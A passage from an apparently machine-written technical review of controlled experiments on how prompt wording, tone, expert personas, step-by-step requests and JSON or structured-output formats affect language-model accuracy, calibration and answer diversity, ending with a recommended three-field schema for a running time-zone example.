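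Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a partial explanation for why prompts with the same meaning get different answers. Let $h$ be the model's internal representation of a prompt and $\pi$ the probability it gives to the correct next token. For a small difference $\Delta h$ between two prompts, approximately,

$$|\Delta \log \pi| \le \|\nabla_h \log \pi\| \cdot \|\Delta h\|.$$

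If the two representations grew closer as the model processed the prompts, this limit would force the probabilities closer too. In small open models, the representations moved apart from layer to layer, which leaves the limit loose. A loose limit doesn't prove that the probabilities differ, but sensitivity fell when Liu and Chu made the representations identical at one layer.

### Step-by-step instructions

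Asking a model without built-in reasoning to think step by step can still have a large effect. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-4o's accuracy on 100 grade-school math problems was 42% when it was asked for the answer directly and 90% when it was asked to think step by step. The request brought no consistent gain on three other question sets. One would expect the largest benefit in multi-step arithmetic, since a model that has to answer at once cannot write out intermediate results.

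*QuantumBench* (2025) reports a test of the same request on ten non-reasoning models with questions about quantum science. Models that started with low accuracy improved little, and the questions that the best models got wrong mostly stayed unsolved. The longer replies also cost more.

Reasoning models do this working without being asked. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) traces their development from OpenAI's o1 through DeepSeek-R1 to Qwen3, which lets users turn reasoning on or off. However, built-in reasoning does not reliably reduce the effect of changes in wording. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) covers a different task, in which models score how well a robot carried out an instruction. Turning on reasoning made GPT-5.1's scores more consistent under paraphrase but Claude Sonnet 4.6's less consistent.

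### Expert roles and promised praise

Telling a model that it is an expert seems to help more with the style of its answers than with their accuracy. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), a study of six models, every version of the expert role lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, though the shortest version lowered it the least. On open-ended tasks, long role descriptions improved scores in five of eight categories, including writing and information extraction.

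*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compares 38 expert roles on 1,140 open-ended questions. A role may make an answer more thorough but also add jargon, and the two effects can cancel out in an overall score. Prompts without a role did better on conceptual questions in fields such as finance and law, where a short, plain explanation worked best.

The evidence on promised rewards is more limited. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) reports an experiment in which prompts offered GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, praise for either caution or confident, concise answers to math problems. With medium reasoning, accuracy was 62.5% under both prompts. With high reasoning, it was 79% with praise for caution and 67% with praise for confidence, a difference of three answers, since each condition had only 24 runs. Hedging was more common with praise for caution,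 but only by two or three replies.

### Politeness and threats

Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, found that GPT-4o answered 84.8% of questions correctly when the prompt was very rude and 80.8% when it was very polite, a gap of two questions on a 50-question test. When they ran the test ten more times in February 2026, the figures were 82.6% and 82.2%.

That repeat appears in a longer paper with the same main title, in which Dobariya and Kumar (2026) also tested four models on 570 MMLU questions, ten times per tone. The very rude prompts included "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" The threatening ones contained threats to destroy the model if it answered wrongly. The table shows average accuracy for five of the seven tones.

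| Model | Neutral | Very polite | Very rude | Flattering | Threatening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 81.0% | 81.2% | 80.8% | 79.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 89.8% | 90.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9% | 72.6% | 67.0% | 60.5% | 64.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 82.4% | 80.3% | 78.0% | 78.1% | 71.2% |

Threats lowered GPT-5 nano's score by 11 points and raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's by about one. Dobariya and Kumar suggest that tone may determine how much a model reasons, but they call this speculative. The small differences are also less reliable than their p-values suggest. For most models, Dobariya and Kumar treated the ten runs as the sample, which shows that a difference would recur on the same 570 questions but not that it would hold for others. Gemini 2.5 Flash's gain amounts to seven or eight questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave practically the same answers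 in all ten runs, so for that model they compared the tones question by question. The drops in score from flattery, threats and extreme rudeness remained significant.

Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, ran a similar test with GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. They put about 1,400 questions from six subjects to the models in three tones, over ten runs. Four of the 54 comparisons within single subjects were statistically significant, but they didn't correct for the number of comparisons, and we would expect two or three significant results by chance alone. When they combined the subjects into sciences and humanities, every difference was under two points.

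The Wharton experiment is the clearest example of wording that has little effect on average but large effects on single questions. Meincke and colleagues compared "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question" on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Averaged over the 198 questions, the two openings made almost no difference. The one significant result was for GPT-4o mini, where "Please" raised the share of questions it got right in most attempts by 6.6 points. On GPT-4o, the same comparison favored "I order you", but not significantly. But on one question GPT-4o's accuracy differed by 61 points between the openings, and on another by 63 points in the opposite direction. The researchers ran each question 100 times with each opening, so gaps that large are very unlikely to be due to chance. Nobody knows how to predict which questions will be affected, so the finding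 gives users no reason to prefer either opening.

### The multi-variant reliability audit

Most of these experiments measured only accuracy. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) also measured how the wording of the question affected confidence. The audit covers 15 open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, but the main results come from ten chat models, and the confidence results from five of those. The five question sets are SST-2 (the sentiment of film reviews), MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another), AG News (news topics), ARC-Challenge, and MMLU-Pro (harder questions with ten options).

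For each set, every model answered the same 500 questions with five prompts. For the last two sets, the prompts were a plain instruction, a version that listed the permitted letters first, a version with three solved examples, a request for step-by-step reasoning, and the bare question followed by "The answer is:". After each answer, a follow-up message with fixed wording asked for the model's confidence as a decimal between 0 and 1.

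The scoring method made the step-by-step prompt look much worse than it was. On ARC-Challenge, the five main models averaged 80% with the other prompts and 14% with this one, below the 25% expected from random guessing. The scoring program looked for the answer letter at the start of the reply, where the models had written words such as "Let's" or "First". When Karmakar and Chatterjee searched the same replies for phrases such as "Final answer: B", the average rose to 76%. When they instead had the models add a single letter after their reasoning, it rose to 81%.

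Calibration also depended on the definition of token probability, which can be either the raw probability of the chosen letter or its share of the total probability given to all valid letters. Switching between these definitions changed ECE by 0.149 on average, and in one case from 0.89 to 0.07.

On MMLU-Pro, all five models stated confidence far above their accuracy. The table leaves out prompts for which a program could read fewer than 80% of the confidence replies.

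| Model | Accuracy | ECE, token probability | ECE, written confidence | Written confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 15.7% | 0.50 | 0.78 | 78 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25.9% | 0.32 | 0.67 | 67 points |
| Phi-4-mini | 29.4% | 0.19 | 0.61 | 61 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.7% | 0.09 | 0.63 | 60 points |
| Mistral 7B | 27.5% | 0.13 | 0.71 | 71 points |

The models were right on fewer than three questions in ten, but their written confidence averaged above 0.8. All five models remained overconfident when the follow-up asked for a percentage. On the four easier sets, written confidence was often about as well calibrated as token probability, and sometimes better, so a test on easy questions alone would have missed the problem.

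The wording of the question also determined whether Mistral 7B gave a usable confidence number. The next table shows the share of its confidence replies that a program could read.

| Question set | Plain instruction | Answer choices first | Three examples | No instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.2% | 94% | 94% | 99% |
| MNLI | 5% | 35% | 95% | 100% |
| AG News | 1% | 37% | 87% | 99% |
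| ARC-Challenge | 21% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| MMLU-Pro | 42% | 100% | 29% | 95% |

On film reviews, the program could read only one reply in 500 with the plain instruction, but nearly all of them with the other three prompts. Karmakar and Chatterjee did not test why. One possible cause is that the plain instruction for multiple-choice questions ended with "Answer with only the letter of the correct option", and this line was still in the conversation when the models were asked for a number. The models also had only eight tokens for the number, so a short preamble could have left no room for it. Asking for a percentage helped, but with the plain instruction more than a third of the replies were still unreadable on four of the five sets, and 90% were unreadable on the worst.

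One prompt had failed almost completely, but a developer who averaged over the prompts would see that 60% to 70% of replies were readable and might attribute this to a slightly unreliable model. Dropping the unreadable replies would hide the failure further, because the calibration score would then cover only the replies that contained a number.

Karmakar and Chatterjee also compared each model's best and worst accuracy across the four prompts other than the step-by-step one. The gap was not reliably smaller for larger models. On film reviews, it was 3 points for Qwen2.5 3B, 50 for Mistral 7B and 92 for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The reasoning model therefore scored at most 8% with one of the prompts, on a task where guessing gets about 50%. The scoring program probably could not interpret many of its replies, especially since the models had only 32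 tokens for an answer and this model normally reasons before answering.

### Chat models, base models and solved examples

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, studied what makes a model less sensitive to changes in the prompt. They compared 50 open models on prompts that differed in details such as capital letters and separators. They measured how combinations of words affect the model's output, rather than accuracy. In "Which one of these animals does NOT lay eggs?", for example, "NOT", "lay" and "eggs" may together make the answer "dogs" more likely. Their score, the average relative change in these effects between two prompts, can range from 0 to 2. The 50 models scored between 1.27 and 1.75.

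Almost all chat models had lower scores than the base models they came from. Solved examples lowered the score further, and for most models the first example caused the largest drop. A zero-shot prompt is therefore somewhat less stable than one with examples, even with a chat model. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that worked examples on math problems mainly showed recent open models what form the answer should take and did not improve their reasoning, which suggests one reason for the drop.

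The score measures changes inside the model, which may not affect the answer. Even when the answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of the important effects changed sign or changed greatly in size. However, models with lower scores gave more consistent answers.

Qin and colleagues also found that larger models were steadier when they compared models within the same family. Choi found the same trend for Qwen3 models between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. These results seem to conflict with the audit, but Karmakar and Chatterjee compared ten models from several families, where differences in training can matter more than size.

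### Knowing the answer and ignoring the instruction

A wording can also fail because the model does not follow it. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, gave five Qwen3.5 models each question twice, once with a normal instruction and once with an instruction to choose a wrong option. Among the questions a model answered correctly under the normal instruction, they counted how often it still gave the correct answer when told to choose a wrong one.

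On ARC-Challenge, the model with 2 billion parameters answered 80% of the questions correctly. On 92% of those, it chose the correct option again even when instructed not to. For the model with 27 billion parameters, the figure was 0.5%. The smaller model could answer many of the questions correctly, so it failed at following the instruction. Results were similar when the models had to report the opposite sentiment of a text.

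In between, the exact wording mattered a great deal. The model with 4 billion parameters ignored the instruction on 36% of the questions on average, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points across three phrasings. Farajidizaji and Raina turned off the models' reasoning and read the choice from the first token, so the models could not work out the right option before avoiding it. Smaller models might do better if they could. Still, it is risky to judge a prompt's instruction about caution or confidence by accuracy alone, because accuracy can stay high while the model ignores the instruction.

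### Choosing a wording

*Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) distinguishes between optimizing a prompt for one model and task and testing a general claim about prompts. The experiments on tone and roles weigh against general claims, since the same phrase helped one model and hurt another. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026), which analyzed 132,000 prompt variations, offers the most general advice. Prompts that used the vocabulary of the field and stated the required action explicitly tended to have steadier scores, as did prompts with higher average scores. The link with average scores may partly arise because a score near 100% has little room to vary.

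Developers can use the same design on a small scale for their own applications. Suppose a developer tries two wordings on 200 typical questions, and on 30 of them only one wording gets the right answer: the first on 18 and the second on 12. The first wording is then three points more accurate. But if each of the 30 had been equally likely to favor either wording, a split at least this uneven would occur more than a third of the time, so the developer has no good reason to prefer the first. If the prompt also asks for confidence, the developer should compare how often each wording produces a readable confidence number and how well calibrated those numbers are. A developer who picks the best of many wordings should check it on new questions, since its top score is partly due to luck, and repeat the test when the model changes.

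## Controlled experiments on output format

Asking for JSON also changes a prompt's wording, and researchers test it with the same design, comparing a prompt that requires a format with one that lets the model answer in prose. The format penalty is accuracy with free-form answers minus accuracy with the format, so a negative penalty means that the format helped. Published results range from gains of more than ten points to losses of more than sixty. Much of this spread comes from differences in how the studies obtained the JSON, what the schema contained and how much room the model had to finish its answer.

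### Five ways to get JSON

The simplest way to get JSON is to ask for it in the prompt, as the time-zone prompt does. The model can still add a sentence before the opening brace or leave out a field.

Many commercial services also have a JSON mode, a setting that makes the model reply in JSON. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, JSON mode makes valid JSON more reliable but does not guarantee that the reply will match a particular schema. To guarantee a match, the developer passes the schema to the service separately, and the service enforces it with constrained decoding. OpenAI calls this Structured Outputs, and its guide recommends it over JSON mode whenever possible.

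Constrained decoding works on the model's probabilities for the next token. It sets the probability of every token that would break the schema to zero and scales up the rest. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, give the rule as

$$p_{\text{constrained}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \propto p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \cdot \mathbf{1}[x_t \text{ is valid}],$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the text so far and the last factor is 1 for a valid token and 0 for any other.

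At the start of its reply, a model might give the word "The" a higher probability than an opening brace. The brace is the only valid token, so the decoder raises its probability to 1. Suppose that at the confidence field, the model gives "90" a probability of 0.45, "95" a probability of 0.15, and an opening quotation mark, which might begin "very high", the remaining 0.40. The schema requires a whole number, so the decoder blocks the quotation mark and divides the other two probabilities by 0.60, which raises them to 0.75 for 90 and 0.25 for 95.

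The decoder checks only whether the next token is valid, which can distort the answer. Suppose the schema accepts only "France" and "United Kingdom". The model gives "France" a probability of 0.4 and "United" 0.6, but after "United" it would write "States" 95% of the time. The decoder allows "United" because it begins a valid answer, then blocks "States" and forces "Kingdom". The model therefore answers "United Kingdom" 60% of the time. Without the constraint, it would write "United Kingdom" only 3% of the time and "France" 40%. Several research groups have developed decoding methods that correct this distortion, and Lee and colleagues set out to measure how much accuracy such methods could recover.

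A fourth way is function calling. The developer describes a function with named arguments, and the model writes a call to it as JSON. The developer can force the model to call the function or let it decide. When OpenAI launched Structured Outputs in 2024, a function call could come with a text reply, but Structured Outputs returned only the JSON, according to an explanation quoted in *OpenAI structured outputs*.

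Finally, the model can answer freely and put the result into JSON afterwards, either in a second call or in a second part of the same reply.

### Why the reasoning has to come first

A model writes its fields from left to right. In the earlier notation, where $x$ is the prompt, $z$ is the reasoning and $a$ is the answer, a model that reasons first draws its answer from $p(a \mid x, z)$. If the answer field comes first, the model draws its answer from $p(a \mid x)$, as if nobody had asked for reasoning, and the reasoning field can then only justify an answer the model has already given.

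In *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026), GPT-4o solved 58.7% of 100 hard competition math problems when its JSON output had a reasoning field followed by an answer field, but only 17.0% when it had just an answer field. Three other models lost less than five percentage points without the reasoning field, perhaps because they reasoned before the JSON despite the instruction not to.

Software can put the answer first without the developer noticing. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, found that GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode put the answer before the reason in every reply to one of their reasoning tasks. Castillo (2024), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs*, traced a similar failure to Google's software for calling Gemini, which sorted the schema's fields alphabetically and so put "answer" before "reasoning". Accuracy with an enforced schema fell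 by more than ten points on all three tasks. The drop disappeared when Castillo renamed the answer field "solution", which comes after "reasoning" alphabetically. A newer version of Google's software seems to have fixed the problem.

The same alphabetical sorting would have harmed the time-zone prompt by putting its fields in the order answer, confidence, reasoning. The model would then have stated both its answer and its confidence before writing out any reasoning.

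### The dispute over the first results

Tam and colleagues ran the first systematic comparison. They gave five models three reasoning tasks (solving school math problems from the GSM8K set, joining the last letters of several names, and tracking objects that people swap) and four classification tasks. The output schemas had only two fields, for the reasoning and the answer. They averaged results over nine prompts to reduce the influence of any single wording. The table shows the GSM8K results for prompts that asked for JSON, with or without a schema.

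| Model | Free text | JSON, no schema | JSON with a schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5% | 87.0% | 23.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0% | 74.7% | 49.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.1% | 64.7% | 48.9% |

Tam and colleagues concluded that format restrictions harm reasoning and that stricter ones generally harm it more. They ruled out parsing errors as the main cause. This is convincing for GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose JSON could almost always be parsed, but less so for Claude 3 Haiku, because 60% of its JSON replies to these problems had parsing errors, a share nearly as large as its loss.

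On classification tasks, by contrast, JSON mode did about as well as free text and sometimes better, with a large gain for Gemini 1.5 Flash on a task with 49 possible diagnoses. Tam and colleagues suggest that the format helped by limiting the answers a model could give. When models answered in free text and then converted the answer to JSON, most scored almost the same as with free text alone.

In *Say What You Mean*, Will Kurt replied for .txt, a company that sells software for structured generation. He objected first that the prompts were unequal. One prompt for the JSON condition included the instruction "You must use the tool" but did not mention JSON, list any fields or say what the tool was. He also objected to the use of another model, Claude 3 Haiku, to extract answers from the replies. On one set of recorded prose replies, a strict search pattern found a correct answer in 35%, Claude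 in 57% and a more flexible pattern in 61%. Developers usually want JSON so that they can avoid this extraction step, so a comparison that uses a capable model to extract answers from prose leaves out the main benefit of the format.

Kurt also reran the three reasoning tasks on Llama 3 8B, and structured generation scored one to four points higher on all of them. This is weaker evidence than his criticism of the prompts. The last-letter task had 150 questions, so its four-point gain is about six questions. Both scores on that task came from a prompt that asked for JSON, so the gain shows that enforcing the format did no harm, but not that JSON was as good as prose. The prompt also contained a solved example, so it was not zero-shot.

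Castillo, who had no commercial interest in the outcome, reran the tasks on Gemini 1.5 Flash. The table gives the zero-shot results, with the field order corrected.

| Task | Free text | Schema in the prompt | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| School math | 93.7% | 93.8% | 93.0% |
| Last letters | 82.7% | 80.0% | 81.3% |
| Swapped objects | 97.2% | 92.3% | 86.2% |

Across these three comparisons and three more with solved examples in the prompt, free text and a schema in the prompt each scored highest three times. The enforced schema did worse than free text in five of the six. It scored 11 points lower on swapped objects, but the difference was at most two points in the other comparisons. Tam and colleagues recorded 48% on school math and 0.7% on last letters with the schema enforced, so nearly all of the loss they found came from the field order and other details of their setup.

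The original paper also reports a later test, with GPT-4o mini, that complicates its conclusion. Accuracy on school math was 94.6% with free text, 87.2% when the prompt requested JSON and 91.7% with an enforced schema. On the last-letters task, the enforced schema gave the highest accuracy. Stricter control therefore did not always lower accuracy, and the dispute did not settle whether any remaining loss of accuracy comes from requesting a format or from enforcing it.

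### The cost of asking and the cost of enforcing

Lee and colleagues designed their experiment to separate the two. They tested ten models with JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX on competition math, graduate-level science and logic puzzles. In one condition they only requested the format in the prompt, and in another they also enforced it in the decoder. They counted a correct answer even if it broke the format, so the scores measure reasoning rather than compliance with the format. Built-in reasoning was off in the main comparison. The table shows the average drop in score due to formatting, in percentage points.

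| Model | Free-form accuracy | Cost when requested | Cost when enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 67.1% | 5.8 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | 6.6 | 8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7% | 3.5 | 6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9% | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | 4.9 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | 5.2 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | −2.5 | 15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | −1.2 | −1.6 (JSON only) |
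| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | −2.5 | −4.3 (JSON only) |

All six open models lost accuracy, and most of the loss appeared when the prompt asked for the format without enforcing it. For JSON, the open models averaged 61.5% with free-form answers, 56.4% when the prompt requested JSON and 54.3% when the format was enforced. Enforcement raised the share of valid JSON from 65% to 96% but lowered accuracy by about two points. A better decoding method could recover at most those two points. Adding solved examples or a full description of the schema to the prompt did not remove the rest of the loss.

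Requesting a format did not lower the average score of three of the four closed models. Part of their advantage came from the logic puzzles, where the format seems to have led GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast to work through the clues more reliably. When the format was enforced, GPT-5.4 nano gained slightly with JSON, and its large overall loss came from the other formats. Enforced XML lowered its math score by 59 points because it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained it for enforced JSON only.

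Scoring again accounted for part of the apparent effect. The program that searched responses for the answers to the math problems missed many correct ones inside the markup. When another model judged the answers instead, the measured loss on those problems fell from 10.1 to 6.6 points.

The remaining loss of accuracy seems to be connected with shorter reasoning. About 71% of the structured replies were shorter than the free-form reply to the same question. Models were least likely to lose a correct answer when the two replies were about equally long, and they lost more than 40% of correct answers where the length changed most. The pattern was nearly the same whether or not the format was enforced. This is a correlation, but it fits the results of the two remedies that Lee and colleagues tried.

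In the first remedy, the model answered freely and a second call converted the reply to the required format. This raised accuracy by an average of 6.8 points over a single formatted reply. It helped significantly in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format and hurt in two. On some science questions, the two-call results beat the free-form answers by seven or eight points. Changing only the format cannot produce such a gain, so the second call must sometimes have repaired a reply or made its answer easier to find.

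The second remedy was to turn on built-in reasoning, which raised accuracy by 9.2 points but significantly lowered it in 11 of the 72 combinations. Built-in reasoning also helps free-form answers, so the fairer comparison is with free-form answers that used it too. In that comparison, the format requirement lowered the open models' accuracy by an average of no more than three points on any of the three tests. A developer who uses a reasoning model therefore risks a much smaller loss of accuracy from JSON than the table shows.

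### Long schemas and truncated answers

In Fan's results, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on MATH-Hard, a set of hard competition problems, fell 36.2 points, from 88.7% with free-form answers to 52.5% with JSON. The same model had lost no accuracy in *The Format Tax*.

The schemas differed greatly in size. Lee and colleagues' schema asked for some reasoning and an answer. Fan's main schema was 1,774 characters long and had 25 fields, including an estimate of the problem's difficulty, a list of potential pitfalls and an alternative method of checking the answer. The model had to fill in seven of the fields for every step of the solution.

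Fan wrote a control prompt that asked for nearly the same content in prose under plain headings, to separate the effect of JSON from the effect of such a demanding prompt.

| Model | Short prompt, free answer | Long prompt, prose | Long prompt, JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

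The extra contents lowered the two weaker models' accuracy by eight or nine points, and putting them into JSON lowered it by another 28 points for Haiku and 19 for the other model. Haiku's 28-point drop was mostly due to a limit on reply length, not the difficulty of writing JSON. Fan had capped replies at 2,048 tokens, and 49% of Haiku's JSON replies reached the cap, nearly all of them wrong. With a cap of 4,096 tokens its accuracy was 81.7%, and with 8,192 it was 84.0%, only 4.7 points below its free-form answers.

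Lee and colleagues used a limit of 8,192 tokens, so their study differed from Fan's in both schema and limit. Fan's comparison of four ways of asking shows that either change alone removes most of Haiku's loss.

| Model | Free answer | Schema of 117 characters | 177 characters | 1,774 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 95.7% | 93.7% | 93.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 90.3% | 86.0% | 55.3% |
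| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 58.7% | 54.3% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 59.0% | 58.3% | 47.1% | 36.3% |

The shortest schema here has one field for the reasoning and one for the answer, and it lowered no model's accuracy by more than a point. The difficulty of the questions does not explain the conflicting results for Haiku, because Haiku's free-form accuracy on the math problems was similar in the two studies (92% and 89%).

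However, truncation does not explain everything. None of GPT-4o mini's replies reached the token limit, and it still solved only 36% when the limit was four times as high. Its replies with the long schema were also longer than its free-form answers, with a median of 852 tokens against 752, so much of the text must have gone into filling fields. Fan's explanation is that keeping track of brackets, fields and quotation marks competes with reasoning for a limited capacity. This is a hypothesis about the model's internal processing, and the experiments measured only its replies.

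Fan also argues that strong models have spare capacity, mainly citing Sonnet, but this evidence is shaky. When Fan later repeated the test with the longest schema, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, down from 93%, while its other scores stayed the same. Fan attributes the drop to changes in Anthropic's service. But a drop that affects only the longest schema looks very much like an effect of the format, which would mean that Sonnet's resistance to such effects depended on the version of the service.

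Question difficulty does affect how much accuracy is lost with JSON. On school math, where all four models solved at least 90% of the problems in free form, JSON changed accuracy by no more than four points. Fan tested the much stronger Claude Opus 4.7 on problems from the AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, and accuracy fell from 96.2% to 91.0% with JSON, a net loss of seven problems out of 133 that could be chance. On a set so hard that Opus solved only 29%, JSON made practically no difference. The effect also depends on the subject. On harder multiple-choice questions, the long schema raised Haiku's score by 15 points in law, where it had to assess every option, and lowered it by 13 in physics.

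The method of getting the JSON made the largest difference. On MATH-Hard, GPT-4o mini solved 60% of the problems with free-form answers, 51% in JSON mode without a schema, 34% with the long schema in the prompt and 10% with a forced function call. With the forced call, the model wrote only the function's arguments, so it could not reason outside them. When it could answer in text first and then submit the result through a function, it solved 59%. The drop for JSON mode was not statistically significant with 100 problems, but the drops for the long schema and the forced call were far too large to be due to chance.

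### Two studies that point elsewhere

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion from Lee and colleagues about why output format lowers performance. Verma had three open models answer 200 school math problems five times each, with built-in reasoning turned off.

| Model | Free answer | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
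| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

Requesting JSON helped two of the models, while enforcing it lowered accuracy in all three, by 25 points for Llama. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because in both, enforcement lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy only one or two points below its level with the request alone. They disagree about the request, which lowered Qwen's accuracy by 6.6 points in one study and raised it by 4.2 in the other, but Verma used much easier problems. The claim that enforcement causes most of the loss therefore rests mostly on Llama 3.1 8B, which Lee and colleagues did not test. If the enforced grammar put the answer before the reasoning or left little room for reasoning, that alone could produce a drop as large as Llama's.

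The Llama result is still a useful warning, because an average over models would have hidden it. Fan cites another study of small models in which strict format enforcement lowered accuracy by up to 8.7 points. Someone who runs an open model has to measure any loss of accuracy on that model.

Verma's first attempt put Qwen3 8B's free-form accuracy at 27%, about 65 points too low, because built-in reasoning had been left on and the replies hit the token limit before reaching an answer. Truncation also distorted the results in Fan's study, where it made JSON look harmful.

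In Verma's tests, enforcement also slowed generation by a factor of 1.05 to 1.27. In a test of function calls, it raised the share of valid calls by Qwen3 8B from 84.5% to 100%, but the share of correct calls only from 52.0% to 57.5%. Llama's calls were all valid without enforcement, and adding it did not increase the number that were correct.

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, found that output format had no effect on GPT-4o's accuracy in 43 of 48 scenarios. They tested eight reasoning tasks in JSON, XML and YAML (a plainer notation for named fields). They kept the prompts as similar as possible across formats, repeated each comparison with several descriptions of the model's role, and examined whether the format, the role description, both or neither changed accuracy.

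The 48 scenarios are 24 combinations of task and format, each judged at two levels of statistical significance. At the stricter level, format had a significant effect in two of the 24, with a loss of 2.7 points in one and a gain of 3.7 in the other. One such result would be expected by chance alone. A non-significant result does not prove that format has no effect. On one task, accuracy was 25% with free text and 33% with JSON, but the difference was not statistically significant.

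With that qualification, the finding agrees with the other studies better than the headline suggests. The schemas again had one field for reasoning and one for the answer, and in Fan's experiment GPT-4o did not lose accuracy with that kind of schema either. Its accuracy in that experiment fell by 14 points when the schema was about 15 times as long.

### A narrower range of answers

The experiments above all used questions with a correct answer. In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, Parikh (2026) tested requests with many good answers, such as "Name a tree" or "Pick a word". Each of the 44 models answered 31 such requests four times, including once with a request for a one-word reply and once with a request for JSON.

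The models often gave the same answers as each other in plain chat, and did so more often in JSON. When asked to pick a word, they answered "serendipity" 41% of the time in plain chat and 64% in JSON, and the number of different words fell from 52 to 36. The most common answer stayed the same in 28 of the 31 categories. JSON mostly made common answers more common, although it sometimes introduced new ones. For example, Claude Fable 5 never gave cerulean as a color in plain chat but gave it every time in JSON.

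Parikh measured the overall change by how surprising each model's answers were, given all the other models' answers. The average surprise fell from 1.80 bits to 1.58. The drop was clear across the whole group but individually significant for only six models. XML had a similar effect, YAML and CSV had no reliable effect, and asking for the answer in square brackets made the answers slightly more varied. Parikh suspects that the main cause is models' training to use JSON and XML for function calls and similar tasks.

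Requesting JSON again accounted for nearly all of the narrowing. Among the 36 models that could produce enforced JSON, the average was 1.79 bits in plain chat, 1.56 with a request and 1.53 with enforcement. The narrowing was mainly between different models' answers. A single model's repeated answers were almost as varied in JSON as in chat, so the result does not show that JSON would greatly inflate sample agreement. It matters most to people who use models for surveys or brainstorming and expect the models to differ.

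### A schema for the time-zone question

For the running example, these results support a short schema that the service can enforce:

```
{"type": "object",
 "properties": {
   "analysis":   {"type": "string"},
   "answer":     {"type": "string"},
   "confidence": {"type": "integer",
                  "minimum": 0, "maximum": 100}},
 "required": ["analysis", "answer", "confidence"],
 "additionalProperties": false}
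```

The field for the reasoning is now called "analysis". The three field names are in alphabetical order, so software that sorts them, as Google's did, will keep the reasoning first. Putting the reasoning before the answer has the strongest support of any choice here, since GPT-4o scored more than 40 points lower when it could not reason before answering.

The format has only three fields because two-field schemas reduced accuracy little or not at all in Fan's tests and in those of Yuan and colleagues, while 25 fields reduced it a great deal for most models. Fields such as a restatement of the question or a list of pitfalls should be added only if a test shows that they help. The analysis has no maximum length, because models lost more correct answers when the format greatly shortened their replies. For the same reason, the limit on the whole reply should be generous, and the developer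 should count how many replies reach it before interpreting the accuracy.

The answer is free text because a list of countries that included France would give the model a hint, and an incomplete list could force it into an answer it would otherwise rarely choose. A fixed list would make scoring easier, though, and Tam and colleagues saw gains on classification tasks with a limited set of answers.

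The confidence must be a whole number, as in the original prompt, but the decoder can now enforce this. Not every service enforces a minimum and maximum, so the program should check the range itself. None of these experiments scored a confidence number, so the only support for putting it last is the argument that a number can take the answer into account only if it is written after the answer.

The prompt should still describe the fields in words, because a decoder can force a model to produce a field without any description of what belongs there. Whether to enforce the schema depends on the model. Enforcing JSON did not lower Claude Haiku 4.5's score, but it lowered Llama 3.1 8B's by 25 points. A developer can measure the effect on a particular model with a few hundred graded questions. If enforcement lowers the score substantially and the model has no built-in reasoning, it is safer to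 let the model answer in prose and convert the reply in a second call. The first prompt should also ask for the confidence, so that the second call only has to copy it.

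## Controlled experiments on how confidence is requested

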